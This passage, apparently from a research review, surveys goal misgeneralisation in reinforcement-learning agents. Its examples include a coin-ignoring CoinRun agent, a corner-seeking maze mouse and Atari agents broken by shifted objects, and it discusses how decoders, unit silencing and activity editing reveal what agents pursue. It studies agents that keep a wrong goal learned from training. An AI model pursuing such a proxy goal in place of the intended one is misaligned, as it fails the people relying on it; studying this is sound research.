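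Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more reliably at test, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the levels with a randomly placed coin, like the baseline in the replication, then it would miss the reward in only about 0.9% of its training episodes in this mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows an agent to keep a wrong goal when the reward it loses by doing so is less than the shortfall that training leaves uncorrected, so training here evidently corrected much of a very small loss.

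The random coin positions used in training don't have to cover the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in computer-generated mazes, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in a random place, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

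In this game, varying the goal's position had a weaker effect. The researchers trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese as long as the region is small, though the experiment did not test this.

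An agent that follows an object may be responding to only one of its features. In another version of the maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on its position. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It had learned to look for the colour more than the shape, although the reward had not favoured either.

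The last of these experiments changed the numbers of keys and chests. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was always useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

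### Later work on the same failure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted their mouse-and-cheese maze directly from the corner maze. Besides proving their theorem, they compared random sampling of layouts with methods that concentrate training on layouts where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best return a layout allows and the return the agent gets. The best return is easy to calculate in the maze because an optimal mouse takes the shortest path to the cheese. A corner-seeking mouse has the most regret in the rare layouts where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods train it on more of those layouts. The regret-based methods were more robust against goal misgeneralisation than random sampling.

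*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use an agent's training history to predict which goals it will pursue. Its agents learn to reach one goal object, or one object and then another in a second stage of training. The paper proposes that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, can describe an agent's goals. This idea comes from Robert Rescorla's models of associative learning in animals, in which cues that appear together compete for associative strength. Under such a model, a coin that always stands at the end of the level could gain little strength if the agent has already learned that going right leads to reward. Miller and Shettleworth's model of how animals learn enclosure shape uses the same principle.

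### Moving the pieces of a familiar game

Moving an object can also disrupt an agent's performance when the object isn't the goal. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on Atari video games. The games' source code is not public, so they altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations. Most make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a harder task is unlikely to explain a fall in score.

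In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. Researchers froze the paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which should make the game easier. The average score of agents trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15. Earlier importance maps of such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave the impression that the agents were tracking the ball.

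Several other variations shift objects. The table gives scores before and after the change for three of the six algorithms that learn from the screen image. DQN learns to estimate the reward each action will bring, and IMPALA's agents use a more complex network than DQN's.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and stationary | 5,431 to 198 | 301 to 9 | 281 to 0 |
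| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 to 1,314 | 1,406 to 1,533 | 11,514 to 10,415 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 to 475 | 1,406 to 1,158 | 11,514 to 8,252 |
| Boxing: players' positions swapped | 92 to 47 | 99 to 57 | 94 to 94 |
| Bowling: player shifted | 34 to 36 | 67 to 63 | 45 to 39 |

The size of the drop depends on the algorithm as well as the change. A shift of three pixels, which people often don't notice, lowered DQN's score by almost nine tenths and PPO's by less than a fifth. Some of these scores are very uncertain, and IMPALA's drops in Space Invaders are well within its margin of error. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between floating blocks of ice, and the scores don't show whether the agents jumped to where the blocks used to be or failed because the image was unfamiliar.

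For comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which lost less of its performance than the other algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10. This contrast probably overstates the typical gap, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations that made most agents do worse and that they expected people to play at least as well as the originals. People also played the altered version last, when they had the most practice.

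### Positions relative to the player

Some agents receive a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds instead of an image. Blüml and colleagues found that changes of colour didn't affect these object-centric agents, but they still did badly in most games whose layout or rules had changed. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue that absolute screen coordinates are part of the problem. In the game Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons. A cauldron just to the right of the player has different screen coordinates on every platform, so an agent given absolute positions has to learn the same response again for each platform.

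Their remedy is to subtract the position and speed of one chosen object, the anchor (usually the player), from those of every other object. If the anchor can face different ways, they also rotate the result into its frame, as in the egocentric formula given earlier. The researchers trained agents with both kinds of input on 13 Atari games, with five training runs per game. They used a simple network that reads a fixed list of objects and a transformer, which can take any number of objects in any order. Another agent learned from the screen image. The scores in the table's top row are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert.

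| Measure | Image | Simple network, absolute | Simple network, relative | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the original games | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Loss when the whole scene shifts | 88% | 44% | 5% | 50% | About 1% |
| Loss in altered games | 7% | 62% | 7% | 30% | 4% |

Shifting the whole scene tests agents that use absolute coordinates, but agents that use relative coordinates cannot fail this test because their input doesn't change, just as an egocentric view doesn't change when everything moves together. Derstroff and colleagues attribute the small losses to chance variation between episodes. The altered games are more informative because their objects disappear, stop or are arranged differently.

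Relative inputs prevented some of the failures. When the researchers hid the opponent in Pong, the scores of both networks with absolute inputs dropped from 18 to about −20, while networks with relative inputs kept their scores. The agent that learned from images also kept its score, although the scores of Blüml and colleagues' image-based agents had collapsed when the opponent froze. Blüml's agents had trained for five times as long, which may matter. A frozen paddle also differs from a hidden one because it still indicates a height for the ball, usually the wrong one.

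In another game, Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers changed the layout of the maze, and relative inputs did not help. With them, the transformer's score fell from 2,449 points to 214, and the simple network's from 3,643 to 241. The averages in the table barely reflect this because they leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

The choice of anchor matters too. Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag in which the agent chases a fleeing target among similar-looking distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches in 500 steps with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target as anchor. With a fixed landmark as anchor, it made only 1.4, about the same as with absolute coordinates (1.8). Positions measured from a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so that property alone doesn't explain the benefit of the player and target anchors. In this game, the agent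 needs to know the target's distance and direction, and only those two anchors supply them directly.

None of these games repeats the coin experiment, and relative inputs probably wouldn't prevent the same failure. An agent that receives relative positions would know its distance from both the coin and the wall behind it. If the two were always together in training, it could still learn to go to the wall. Relative coordinates make some rules easier to learn, but the agent still needs rewards that distinguish the coin from the wall.

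### What a moved object shows about the goal

If an agent follows the object to many new places more often than an agent that ignores it would, then the object guides its behaviour. The result doesn't show which feature the agent responds to, as the yellow gem example illustrates, or that the agent would follow the object everywhere. A mouse might go to the corner by default and turn aside only for cheese near its path, so the experimenter should place the object at several distances from the usual route and score each distance separately.

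If the agent ignores the moved object, it may be heading for the old place, for something else there (such as a wall), or in a learned direction. It may also fail to recognise the object against an unfamiliar background. A sham change, which keeps the object in its usual place but changes the background, would control for this.

### A goal or a habit?

An agent that goes to the old spot doesn't necessarily want to be there. It could have learned a set of reactions that happened to lead there, without its network representing a destination.

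Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path. In one, the path comes from an agent, which heads for some goal with occasional random moves. In the other, it comes from a device, which is a fixed table that assigns an action to whatever kind of square lies directly ahead. If τ is the path, R a possible goal, d a possible table, and η the weight given to each in advance, the probabilities of the path are

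p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Under one definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the agent explanation gives the path a higher probability, on average, than the alternative explanation does. One test of this definition used a 20 by 20 grid. Some paths led from random starting squares straight to the goal's old location while the true goal was elsewhere, and the agent explanation received a probability above 99.9%. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorised one route, wandering at random until they hit that route and then following it to the end. For these paths, the agent explanation received only about 7%.

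The result depends on which devices are compared. A table listing an action for each of the 400 squares could also produce straight paths to the old goal from any start, but it was not among the candidates. The researchers applied the calculation to paths generated by rules they had written, not to their trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

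In a more direct test with CoinRun, researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. If it had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different things. In terms of the rat experiments, the policy showed directional responding. It had also learned to avoid obstacles, so it was more flexible than a fixed series of moves, but the result gives no evidence that it was heading for a particular place.

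If the agent ignores the moved object, two further tests would help to show whether it is heading for the goal's old location or repeating a habitual route. The experimenter could start the agent beyond that location, or block the usual way there and leave open a detour that begins in the opposite direction.

| Test | Aims for the old place | Keeps to a learned direction | Repeats a memorised route |
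|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start | Reaches the old place | Reaches the old place | Reaches the old place |
| Start beyond the old place | Turns back | Moves further away | Wanders or gets stuck |
| Usual way blocked, detour open | Takes the detour | Pushes against the barrier | Gets stuck |

The experimenter would have to use starting points and detours that did not occur in training, since an agent can learn a separate reaction for every situation it has met. It would also help to show that the same agent can find its way back or around a barrier to reach a goal it is known to pursue. Without this check, an agent that gets stuck may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it.

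The corner-seeking mouse is more likely than the coin agent to have a goal. Its mazes differed, so no single route or direction would always have led it to the corner. But it might follow a rule, such as taking whichever passage leads towards the corner of the image, without planning the whole route. A maze in which the only path to the corner starts with a long stretch away from it would test that explanation. Measurements inside a maze-solving network are another way to check whether it has a destination.

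## What decides whether an agent learns absolute or relative cues?

Langosco and colleagues trained the coin agent and the maze mouse with the same algorithm, but the coin agent learned to keep moving right and the mouse learned to go to a corner. Moving right in a maze often leads to a dead end, so that rule would have earned the mouse less reward. What an agent learns depends partly on which rules work in training, but also on its actions, its senses and how easily its network picks up each rule. Researchers have varied these factors separately, mostly in small simulated arenas.

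### The task and the available actions

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, compared two tasks in the same simulated room, 2.75 metres square with a different colour on each wall. In the guidance task, the goal is invisible and never moves, so the agent has to find it from the walls. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marks the goal, and both move together to a random place every 10 trials. The agent observes a small colour image covering 240 degrees, gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. It learns with a version of DQN that uses a network without memory.

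Vijayabaskaran and Cheng define an agent's strategy by whether it chooses allocentric or egocentric actions. The allocentric actions were six moves in fixed directions of the room and six turns to face one of those directions. The egocentric actions were to step forward, turn 60 degrees left or turn 60 degrees right. When an agent had both kinds, the researchers included four copies of each egocentric action, so that there were 12 options of each kind and random choices favoured neither. On average over 15 simulations, these agents mostly chose allocentric actions in the guidance task and egocentric actions in the aiming task.

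The number of different responses the network must learn helps to explain the result. If the hidden goal lies due east of the agent, the correct allocentric action is "move east" in all six views from that spot. With egocentric actions, the agent should step forward in one view and turn in the others. The reverse is true in aiming. With egocentric actions, the agent should step forward whenever the cylinder is straight ahead, anywhere in the room. With allocentric actions, the network must work out from the walls which way the agent is facing before it can choose between "move east" and "move north".

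Agents with only allocentric or only egocentric actions could still learn both the guidance and aiming tasks. In guidance, the two groups learned at similar speeds, and those with allocentric actions ended up slightly better. In aiming, agents with egocentric actions learned much faster.

The researchers also recorded the activity of each of the 50 units in the layer before the action choice, across the room and for six headings. They called a unit place-like if it was active in one part of the room whichever way the agent faced, and vector-like if it was active when something lay at a particular distance and direction from the agent.

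| Task | With allocentric actions | With egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (hidden, fixed goal) | Many place-like units, with more of them near the goal | No place-like units |
| Aiming (visible, moving goal) | Few place-like units, and far fewer vector-like units than with egocentric actions | Mostly vector-like units |

Neither the task nor the kind of action was enough to predict which types of units an agent developed. Place-like units mattered most to behaviour in the guidance task with allocentric actions, where adding noise to them harmed performance more than adding it to other units. In the aiming task, adding noise to a single unit of any type ruined performance.

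To test generalisation, the researchers withheld 20% of the starting places in guidance and 20% of the goal places in aiming, then tested the trained agents on those. In guidance, agents with egocentric actions reached the goal less often from new starting places, and their performance fell more than the others' as the room grew from 2.75 to 5.5 metres across, although room size had barely affected their training curves. In aiming, the researchers removed the walls and then the lamps. Agents with allocentric actions then learned much less well and generalised worse, as one would expect if they had needed those features to determine their heading. Agents with egocentric actions learned just as well and generalised better.

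These tests show which strategies an agent can learn and extend to new places, but not what it does when cues conflict. Allocentric actions, such as "move east", would complicate a test of cue conflict because the simulator fixes which way east is, and the agent never observes it. Suppose an experimenter rotated the coloured walls by 90 degrees but left the directions of the actions unchanged. At the centre of the room, an agent whose choice depends only on place would still choose the direction it had learned there, so it would set off towards the goal's absolute location even though it can see only the walls. Away from the centre, the colours would match a different part of the trained room, and the agent would change course. Its first heading and its later search could therefore support opposite conclusions about which cue it uses.

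### When two signals point to the goal

In *Visual and Goal Vector Signals Interact to Shape Behavior and Spatial Representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2025) gave an agent in the guidance task a second input, a goal vector made up of the distance and direction to the hidden goal and the agent's own heading. The simulator calculates this vector as a stand-in for what an animal might get from path integration. In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026) extended this work to test what happens when the two signals disagree.

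Some agents had both vision and the vector throughout training, while others lost one of the two at random for 10 trials in every 30. After training, the researchers tested ten agents of each kind with one input removed. The agents that had trained with interruptions navigated almost perfectly with either input alone. The agents that had trained without interruptions reached the goal in about 56% of trials with vision alone and 39% with the vector alone. They had learned to depend on both inputs, even though the vector was enough to solve the task and is much simpler to use than an image. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that training strengthened both parts of the network because both predicted where the goal was.

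According to the 2025 abstract, agents with uninterrupted inputs relied more on vision. In the 2026 paper, the difference between 56% and 39% was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a general preference for vision is weak. The low scores may also exaggerate how much the agents needed each input, because the agents had never had one missing before.

The effect of noise depended on its type. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng use "pose noise" for errors that act as if the camera or the goal were in a slightly different place, and "sensor noise" for random changes to pixels or to the network's first responses. Among agents with uninterrupted inputs, strong pose noise in one signal made them rely on the other. When later tested with only the affected signal, now free of noise, these agents did no better than an untrained network. Moderate sensor noise in the image had the opposite effect,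 raising success with vision alone from 56% to 77%, while success with the vector alone fell from 39% to 20%, a drop just short of significance. The researchers compare this to regularisation, which makes training harder in ways that discourage a network from depending on a few details.

Losing an unreliable signal can also speed up learning. Stackman and Herbert found that rats with inner-ear damage learned a water maze faster than healthy rats when their holding box moved between trials. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng reproduced the pattern with two agents that trained first from one starting place and then from four. The agent with only vision adapted faster than the agent that also had a moderately noisy vector, perhaps because the second agent had learned to combine its signals in a way that worked only from the first starting place.

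Vijayabaskaran and Cheng created a conflict by turning the vector by a set angle and leaving the view unchanged. They tested agents that had trained with interruptions and had never encountered a conflict. When agents had only the vector, success fell quickly as the angle grew. Agents with both inputs did better, so vision was correcting some of the error. The active areas of the place-like units turned almost as far as the vector when it was the only input, and much less when the agent could also see. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng attribute this tolerance of the conflict to the interrupted training, but they did not run the same test on agents with uninterrupted training.

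The success rate doesn't show whether an agent averaged the signals or switched between them. The simulator recalculated the vector after every step, so it never pointed to one fixed false goal. An agent that obeyed it would always travel at the same angle α to the true direction, and in open space each unit of travel would bring it closer to the goal by

cos α.

An agent that always heads 30 degrees off course would still reach the goal along a curve. At 90 degrees it would circle the goal, and beyond that it would move away. These agents move on a hexagonal grid, though, so if an agent is one step from the goal and heads 60 degrees off course, it lands on another point one step from the goal and could circle there until time runs out. The agent's first heading in each trial would distinguish averaging from switching more clearly.

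### The frame of the input

An agent's input can be a view from its own position (egocentric) or a map with fixed axes (allocentric). The information in the input also matters. Govoni and Romanczuk's agents took more direct paths once they could sense distance. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) compared all four combinations of egocentric and allocentric input and actions. In its task, based on experiments with chimpanzees, a subordinate agent on a grid gains 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see.

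Networks trained only to judge whether the dominant could see the food were over 90% accurate after four passes through the examples when given a map, but only about 83% accurate after twenty when given an egocentric view. The order reversed when agents had to walk to the food and learn from reward. Agents with egocentric input and actions took the food in 93% of the episodes in which it was safe, compared with 78% for agents with allocentric input and actions. Agents with an egocentric view and allocentric actions took it in only 33%.

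This last combination worked best in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's guidance task. Their coloured walls reveal which way the agent is facing, whereas the egocentric input in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* leaves out the agent's heading and has no landmark showing north. An agent that sees food ahead therefore can't tell whether to choose "north" or "east". It had a memory and always started facing east, so it could in principle have tracked its heading, but it didn't learn to do so efficiently. The food was also always in view at the start, which favours an agent that approaches what it sees. Labash and colleagues compare this to walking towards a visible building, where a map would probably only complicate matters.

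An agent can also use both frames. Shani and Dayan (2026), in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, built one that moves on a grid of 20 by 20 squares containing identical U-shaped barriers. It receives its coordinates and a small view of the squares around it, oriented to its heading. For each frame it learns a successor representation, which records how often each state is likely to follow a given state and action, with later visits counting for less:

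M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s′) ].

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is a possible future state and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The term 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over possible futures. The agent estimates the value of an action by adding a weighted sum of the allocentric entries to a weighted sum of the egocentric ones.

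The barriers and the reward moved every 1,000 episodes, so each change was a relocation test, though the agent kept learning. Shani and Dayan compared the full agent, which had both an allocentric and an egocentric map, with one that had only the allocentric map, in 30 sets of five layouts. The allocentric agent got caught in the new barriers and avoided empty squares where barriers used to stand, so its avoidance was tied to absolute locations. The full agent avoided the barriers in their new places soon after each change. The learned values in its allocentric map rose smoothly towards the reward, while its egocentric map lowered the value of heading into a barrier.

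The advantage depended on what the layouts had in common. It was smaller when the barriers varied in size and orientation, and also when the agent had a wider view, perhaps because fewer places then look alike. An agent that learned directly from the egocentric view, without the successor representation, did little better than the allocentric one. Shani and Dayan also gave the full agent a head start by initialising its egocentric map with average movements from all five layouts, including those it had not yet reached, but they tuned the settings that both agents shared to suit the allocentric one.

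### What training holds constant

In the poster arena, the goal is always 100 units east of the poster and 50 units from the east wall, so an agent can use either distance to find the goal's east–west position. Training could instead move the poster in each episode to a random point within 104 units of the middle of its wall and keep the goal fixed. An agent that goes 100 units east of the poster would then reach the 20-unit platform only when the poster is within 10 units of the middle, which happens in about one episode in ten, while an agent that measures from the wall would always reach it.

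Most agents measure imperfectly, and then a randomised cue can keep some value. Let the agent aim at a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight w on the poster. Let σ be the standard deviation of the poster's random shift, r the typical error in measuring from the poster and s the typical error in measuring from the wall. If the errors and the shift are independent, the average squared miss is

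w²(σ² + r²) + (1 − w)²s²,

which is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + r² + σ²).

With s = 20 and r = 10, the best weight is 0.8 if the poster never moves. The random slide described above has a standard deviation of 60, which reduces the best weight to about 0.1. If the agent measures perfectly from the wall, any random movement of the poster reduces the best weight to 0.

An agent learns to rely on cues whose relation to the goal stays constant during training, so randomising a cue's position removes only the information that the movement disrupts. An agent without a compass can still use a poster that slides along the north wall to tell which wall is north. If the poster also changed walls at random, the agent could no longer do this and would have to guess among the corners.

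| What moves between training episodes | Goal's distance from the east wall | Goal's distance from the poster | Cue that finds its east–west position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Constant | Constant | Either, or any mixture |
| Poster | Constant | Varies | Wall |
| Poster and goal together | Varies | Constant | Poster |
| Goal alone | Varies | Varies | Neither |

In the first row, if the agent measures perfectly, every value of w gives the same reward. Training then favours neither cue, and the outcome depends on the network and on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a repetition of the yellow-gem experiment in which changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The researchers traced the preference to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the network happened to use to detect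 the goal.

Agents show some other preferences more consistently. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the real goal that are easier to detect or give more frequent feedback. In the corner maze experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), agents learned a location instead of a feature of the goal under every training method tested. The researchers suggest that position may be easier to learn or more prominent in the input, but they did not test these explanations.

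### What a designer can change

To train an agent to follow the poster, a designer should move the poster and the goal together over a wide range while the walls stay still. To train it to follow the walls, the designer should move the poster and leave the goal in place. In both cases, the unwanted cue has to fail often enough, and by a large enough distance, that the agent loses reward by following it. This recommendation has the best support because it follows from the arithmetic and agrees with the coin and maze experiments, although the cheese's position had to vary over a large region in the mouse experiment. The evidence for other changes is narrower.

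| Change | What the evidence supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt each input during training | Agents learned to navigate with either input alone | Does not determine which input the agent follows when both are present |
| Add pose noise to the unwanted input | Agents relied on the other input | Tested in one simulated room, and sensor noise could have the opposite effect |
| Match the frame of the actions to the task | Agents generalised better to new starts and goals | The researchers did not put the cues in conflict |
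| Add an egocentric map | Avoidance moved with the barriers | Simple grid, and the map began with some knowledge of later layouts |

These experiments used different arenas and scores, so they can't show which change has the largest effect. A designer could compare the changes by training agents with each one in the poster arena, freezing the agents, and measuring the cue weight when the poster slides.

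Choosing training layouts by regret could reduce the guesswork. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent cannot keep a wrong goal, as they define it, if training comes close to minimising its worst-case expected regret. Current methods don't always achieve this. The designer still has to include layouts in which the cues disagree, because an agent that follows the poster has no regret in an arena where the poster never moves.

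## Do measurements inside the network agree with the behavioural tests?

Few studies have both examined the inside of a network and moved something in the same agent's surroundings. In those that have, the two kinds of evidence mostly agree, but the internal measurements explain only part of the behaviour. Two networks can have the same cue weight but produce it in different ways. To find out how a network produces its behaviour, an experimenter can record every unit at every step, or change a unit's activity and rerun the same episode. Researchers have mainly mapped where units are active, trained decoders to read information from them, silenced units, and overwritten their activity.

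A network can encode information that it does not use. It encodes a quantity, such as the distance to the poster, if someone can predict that quantity from the activity of its units. It uses the quantity if changing only the activity that encodes it would change the network's actions. In the poster arena, a policy that steers by the compass and walls might still have memory units whose activity depends on where the poster hangs, because the poster passed through its view. Sliding the poster would still give a cue weight of 0.

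### Maps of unit activity

To map a unit's activity, the experimenter divides the arena into small squares, runs the frozen policy and averages the activity in each square. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used 32 by 32 squares and also mapped activity across 20 ranges of heading. They first trained a recurrent network, with supervised learning, to track position from speed and turning. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units were active at regularly spaced places, as grid cells in the brain are. The researchers then built this kind of network into an agent that learned to find hidden goals by reinforcement learning, and about a fifth of the units in the same layer were also grid-like.

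A map of a unit's activity can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test for, whereas a relocation test covers only the cues the experimenter chooses to move. But a map can leave open which cue drives the unit, as in Liu and Borisyuk's simulated pool, and it can mislead about what the network uses. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes a network trained without reinforcement learning to estimate a simulated animal's location. All its hidden units received the animal's heading and used it to work out the location, yet their activity depended little or not at all on heading. The units with the sharpest place maps also tended to have weaker connections to the output units.

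### Does seeing a landmark or using it build the stronger encoding?

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) compared maps of the same unit with a landmark present and absent. The agents had to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor along the top of a square arena. One section of the corridor's white wall was pink, and in each training episode that section was open with probability p. Opening it created a shortcut and removed the pink landmark. The landmark was therefore present in nine out of ten episodes for agents trained with p = 0.1, and in two out of ten for agents trained with p = 0.8.

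The researchers froze copies of each network at 36 points in training. They ran each copy from the same 50 starts with the shortcut closed and again with it open, and mapped the 64 units of the recurrent layer in both conditions. A unit's landmark sensitivity was the absolute difference between its two maps. The maps clearly differed when this score was above about 20.

Early in training, sensitivity fell as the units' place maps formed, and it fell less in agents that saw the landmark more often. Later the order reversed. Agents with p of 0.3 or more learned to take the shortcut nearly every time it was open, and average sensitivity rose above 20 in the agents that came close to this rate. Agents with p = 0.1 took the shortcut only about half the time and ended with lower sensitivity, although they had seen the landmark most. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to choose a route strengthens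 its encoding more than seeing it often does.

However, the score does not fully separate the encoding from the behaviour. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever it is open will pass through the same places on different headings in the two conditions. A unit that responded only to heading, and not to the pink wall, would then have a different map in each condition, and so a high score. Scores would therefore tend to rise as agents learned to use the shortcut. The opening also changes the distances the agent observes, so a unit could respond to the gap instead of the colour.

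Liu and Borisyuk considered a similar objection to another of their measures, which compares the whole layer's activity on the way to the shortcut with its activity on the way to the corridor's ordinary entrance. The two patterns became more distinct with training, even at similar places in the arena, which they interpret as a sign of the agent's planned route. A relocation test could show the choice only after the agent had turned. To check whether the result came from changes in what the agents saw, they replayed one agent's recorded actions through all the networks. The patterns still became more distinct with training, but the differences between values of p shrank or disappeared. The networks were not choosing the actions in this test, so the patterns may reflect recent views and turns more than a plan. The landmark score would need the same control before it could reliably be used to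 compare seeing a cue with using it.

These maps avoid the problem with the formula printed in Liu and Borisyuk's water-maze paper because the later paper divides by the sum of the weights.

### Decoders

A decoder is a separate model trained to predict some quantity from the activity of the agent's units, without changing the agent's weights. If it predicts well on new episodes, the activity contains information about that quantity, even when no single unit has a clear map.

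Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents on Google Street View photographs to reach a series of destinations in London, Paris and New York. Each agent saw a 60-degree section of the view and received the goal as a list of numbers showing how close the goal was to fixed points on the map. The researchers trained decoders on the 256 memory units that received the goal, to predict the agent's position, the goal's position and the goal's direction relative to the agent's heading. Decoders are useful here because an experimenter can't easily move a building in the photographs. The position estimates were noisy, and the direction estimates were wrong by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guessing.

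These units received the goal's position as input, so finding it in their activity shows little. The goal's direction was not in the input and had to be calculated from the agent's position, its heading and the goal's position, but the decoder had a hidden layer and could have done some of that calculation itself. The number of steps the agents took grew in proportion to the distance to the goal, which is better navigation than a 60-degree error would suggest. The decoder may have missed some information, or the agents may have learned which way to turn at particular junctions without needing an accurate direction. Mirowski and colleagues did not test whether the agents used the decoded information.

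Banino and colleagues used a linear decoder, which is less able than a nonlinear one to compute the answer itself. They decoded the distance and compass direction to the goal from the layer that controlled the agent's actions, and compared the decoding errors with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next few steps. Larger errors went with less accurate behaviour, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in absolute value, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation.

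Decoders also share a weakness with training scores when nothing in the arena moves. Take the south-west corner of the poster arena as the origin, so that the poster hangs at the point (150, 300). The distance from an agent at (x, y) to the poster is

√((x − 150)² + (y − 300)²).

If a network tracked its position using only the walls and compass, a decoder could still calculate the distance to the poster from the network's x and y. Successful decoding would therefore not show that the network represents the poster. To test that, the experimenter would have to move the poster 60 units and check whether the decoder's estimate changed to match. This is a relocation test that measures the decoder's output instead of the agent's path.

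### Silencing units

Setting a unit's activity to zero while the agent runs shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on that unit, which maps and decoders can't show. Banino and colleagues used this method on their agent's memory of the goal. Each time the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the grid-like layer. It received this stored pattern, called the goal code, as an extra input until it next reached the goal.

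Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the 256 units that produced the goal code, choosing the units in three different ways and running 100 episodes for each. The average score was 126.1 after silencing the most grid-like units, 152.5 after silencing random units, and 151.7 after silencing units that had several patches of activity but no regular grid. Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points, so the agent reached the goal two to three fewer times per episode without the most grid-like units.

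The researchers describe this effect as relatively mild and suggest that the agent had a chance to learn to cope, because they silenced a random 20% of the goal code during training to keep it from failing completely in the test. The controls may also have been slightly too gentle, because they spared units that were strongly tuned to direction. The researchers don't describe sparing such units in the grid-like set, and about a tenth of the grid-like units in the earlier network were also tuned to direction. The test used only the best-performing agent, so it doesn't show how often training produces the same dependence.

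This experiment shows that the grid-like units contributed to finding the goal, but not whether the walls, a coloured object in the arena or the agent's own movements kept those units aligned with the room. A relocation test could distinguish these possibilities, but it would not show which units were responsible.

### Editing activity

An experimenter can also replace activity instead of removing it. Banino and colleagues froze an agent's weights and let it reach the goal six times, then swapped the goal code for the pattern the layer had produced at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, as a rat does in a water maze when the platform is missing. Nothing in the arena had moved, so the change in destination must have come from the goal code.

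*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports both behavioural and internal tests on one of the maze mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose at a junction between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. A statistical model predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the junction to the cheese along the path, and from the junction to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path, which suggests that the cheese had more influence when it was close to the agent in the image.

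About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese within the same maze, inspected the channels, and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information about the maze.

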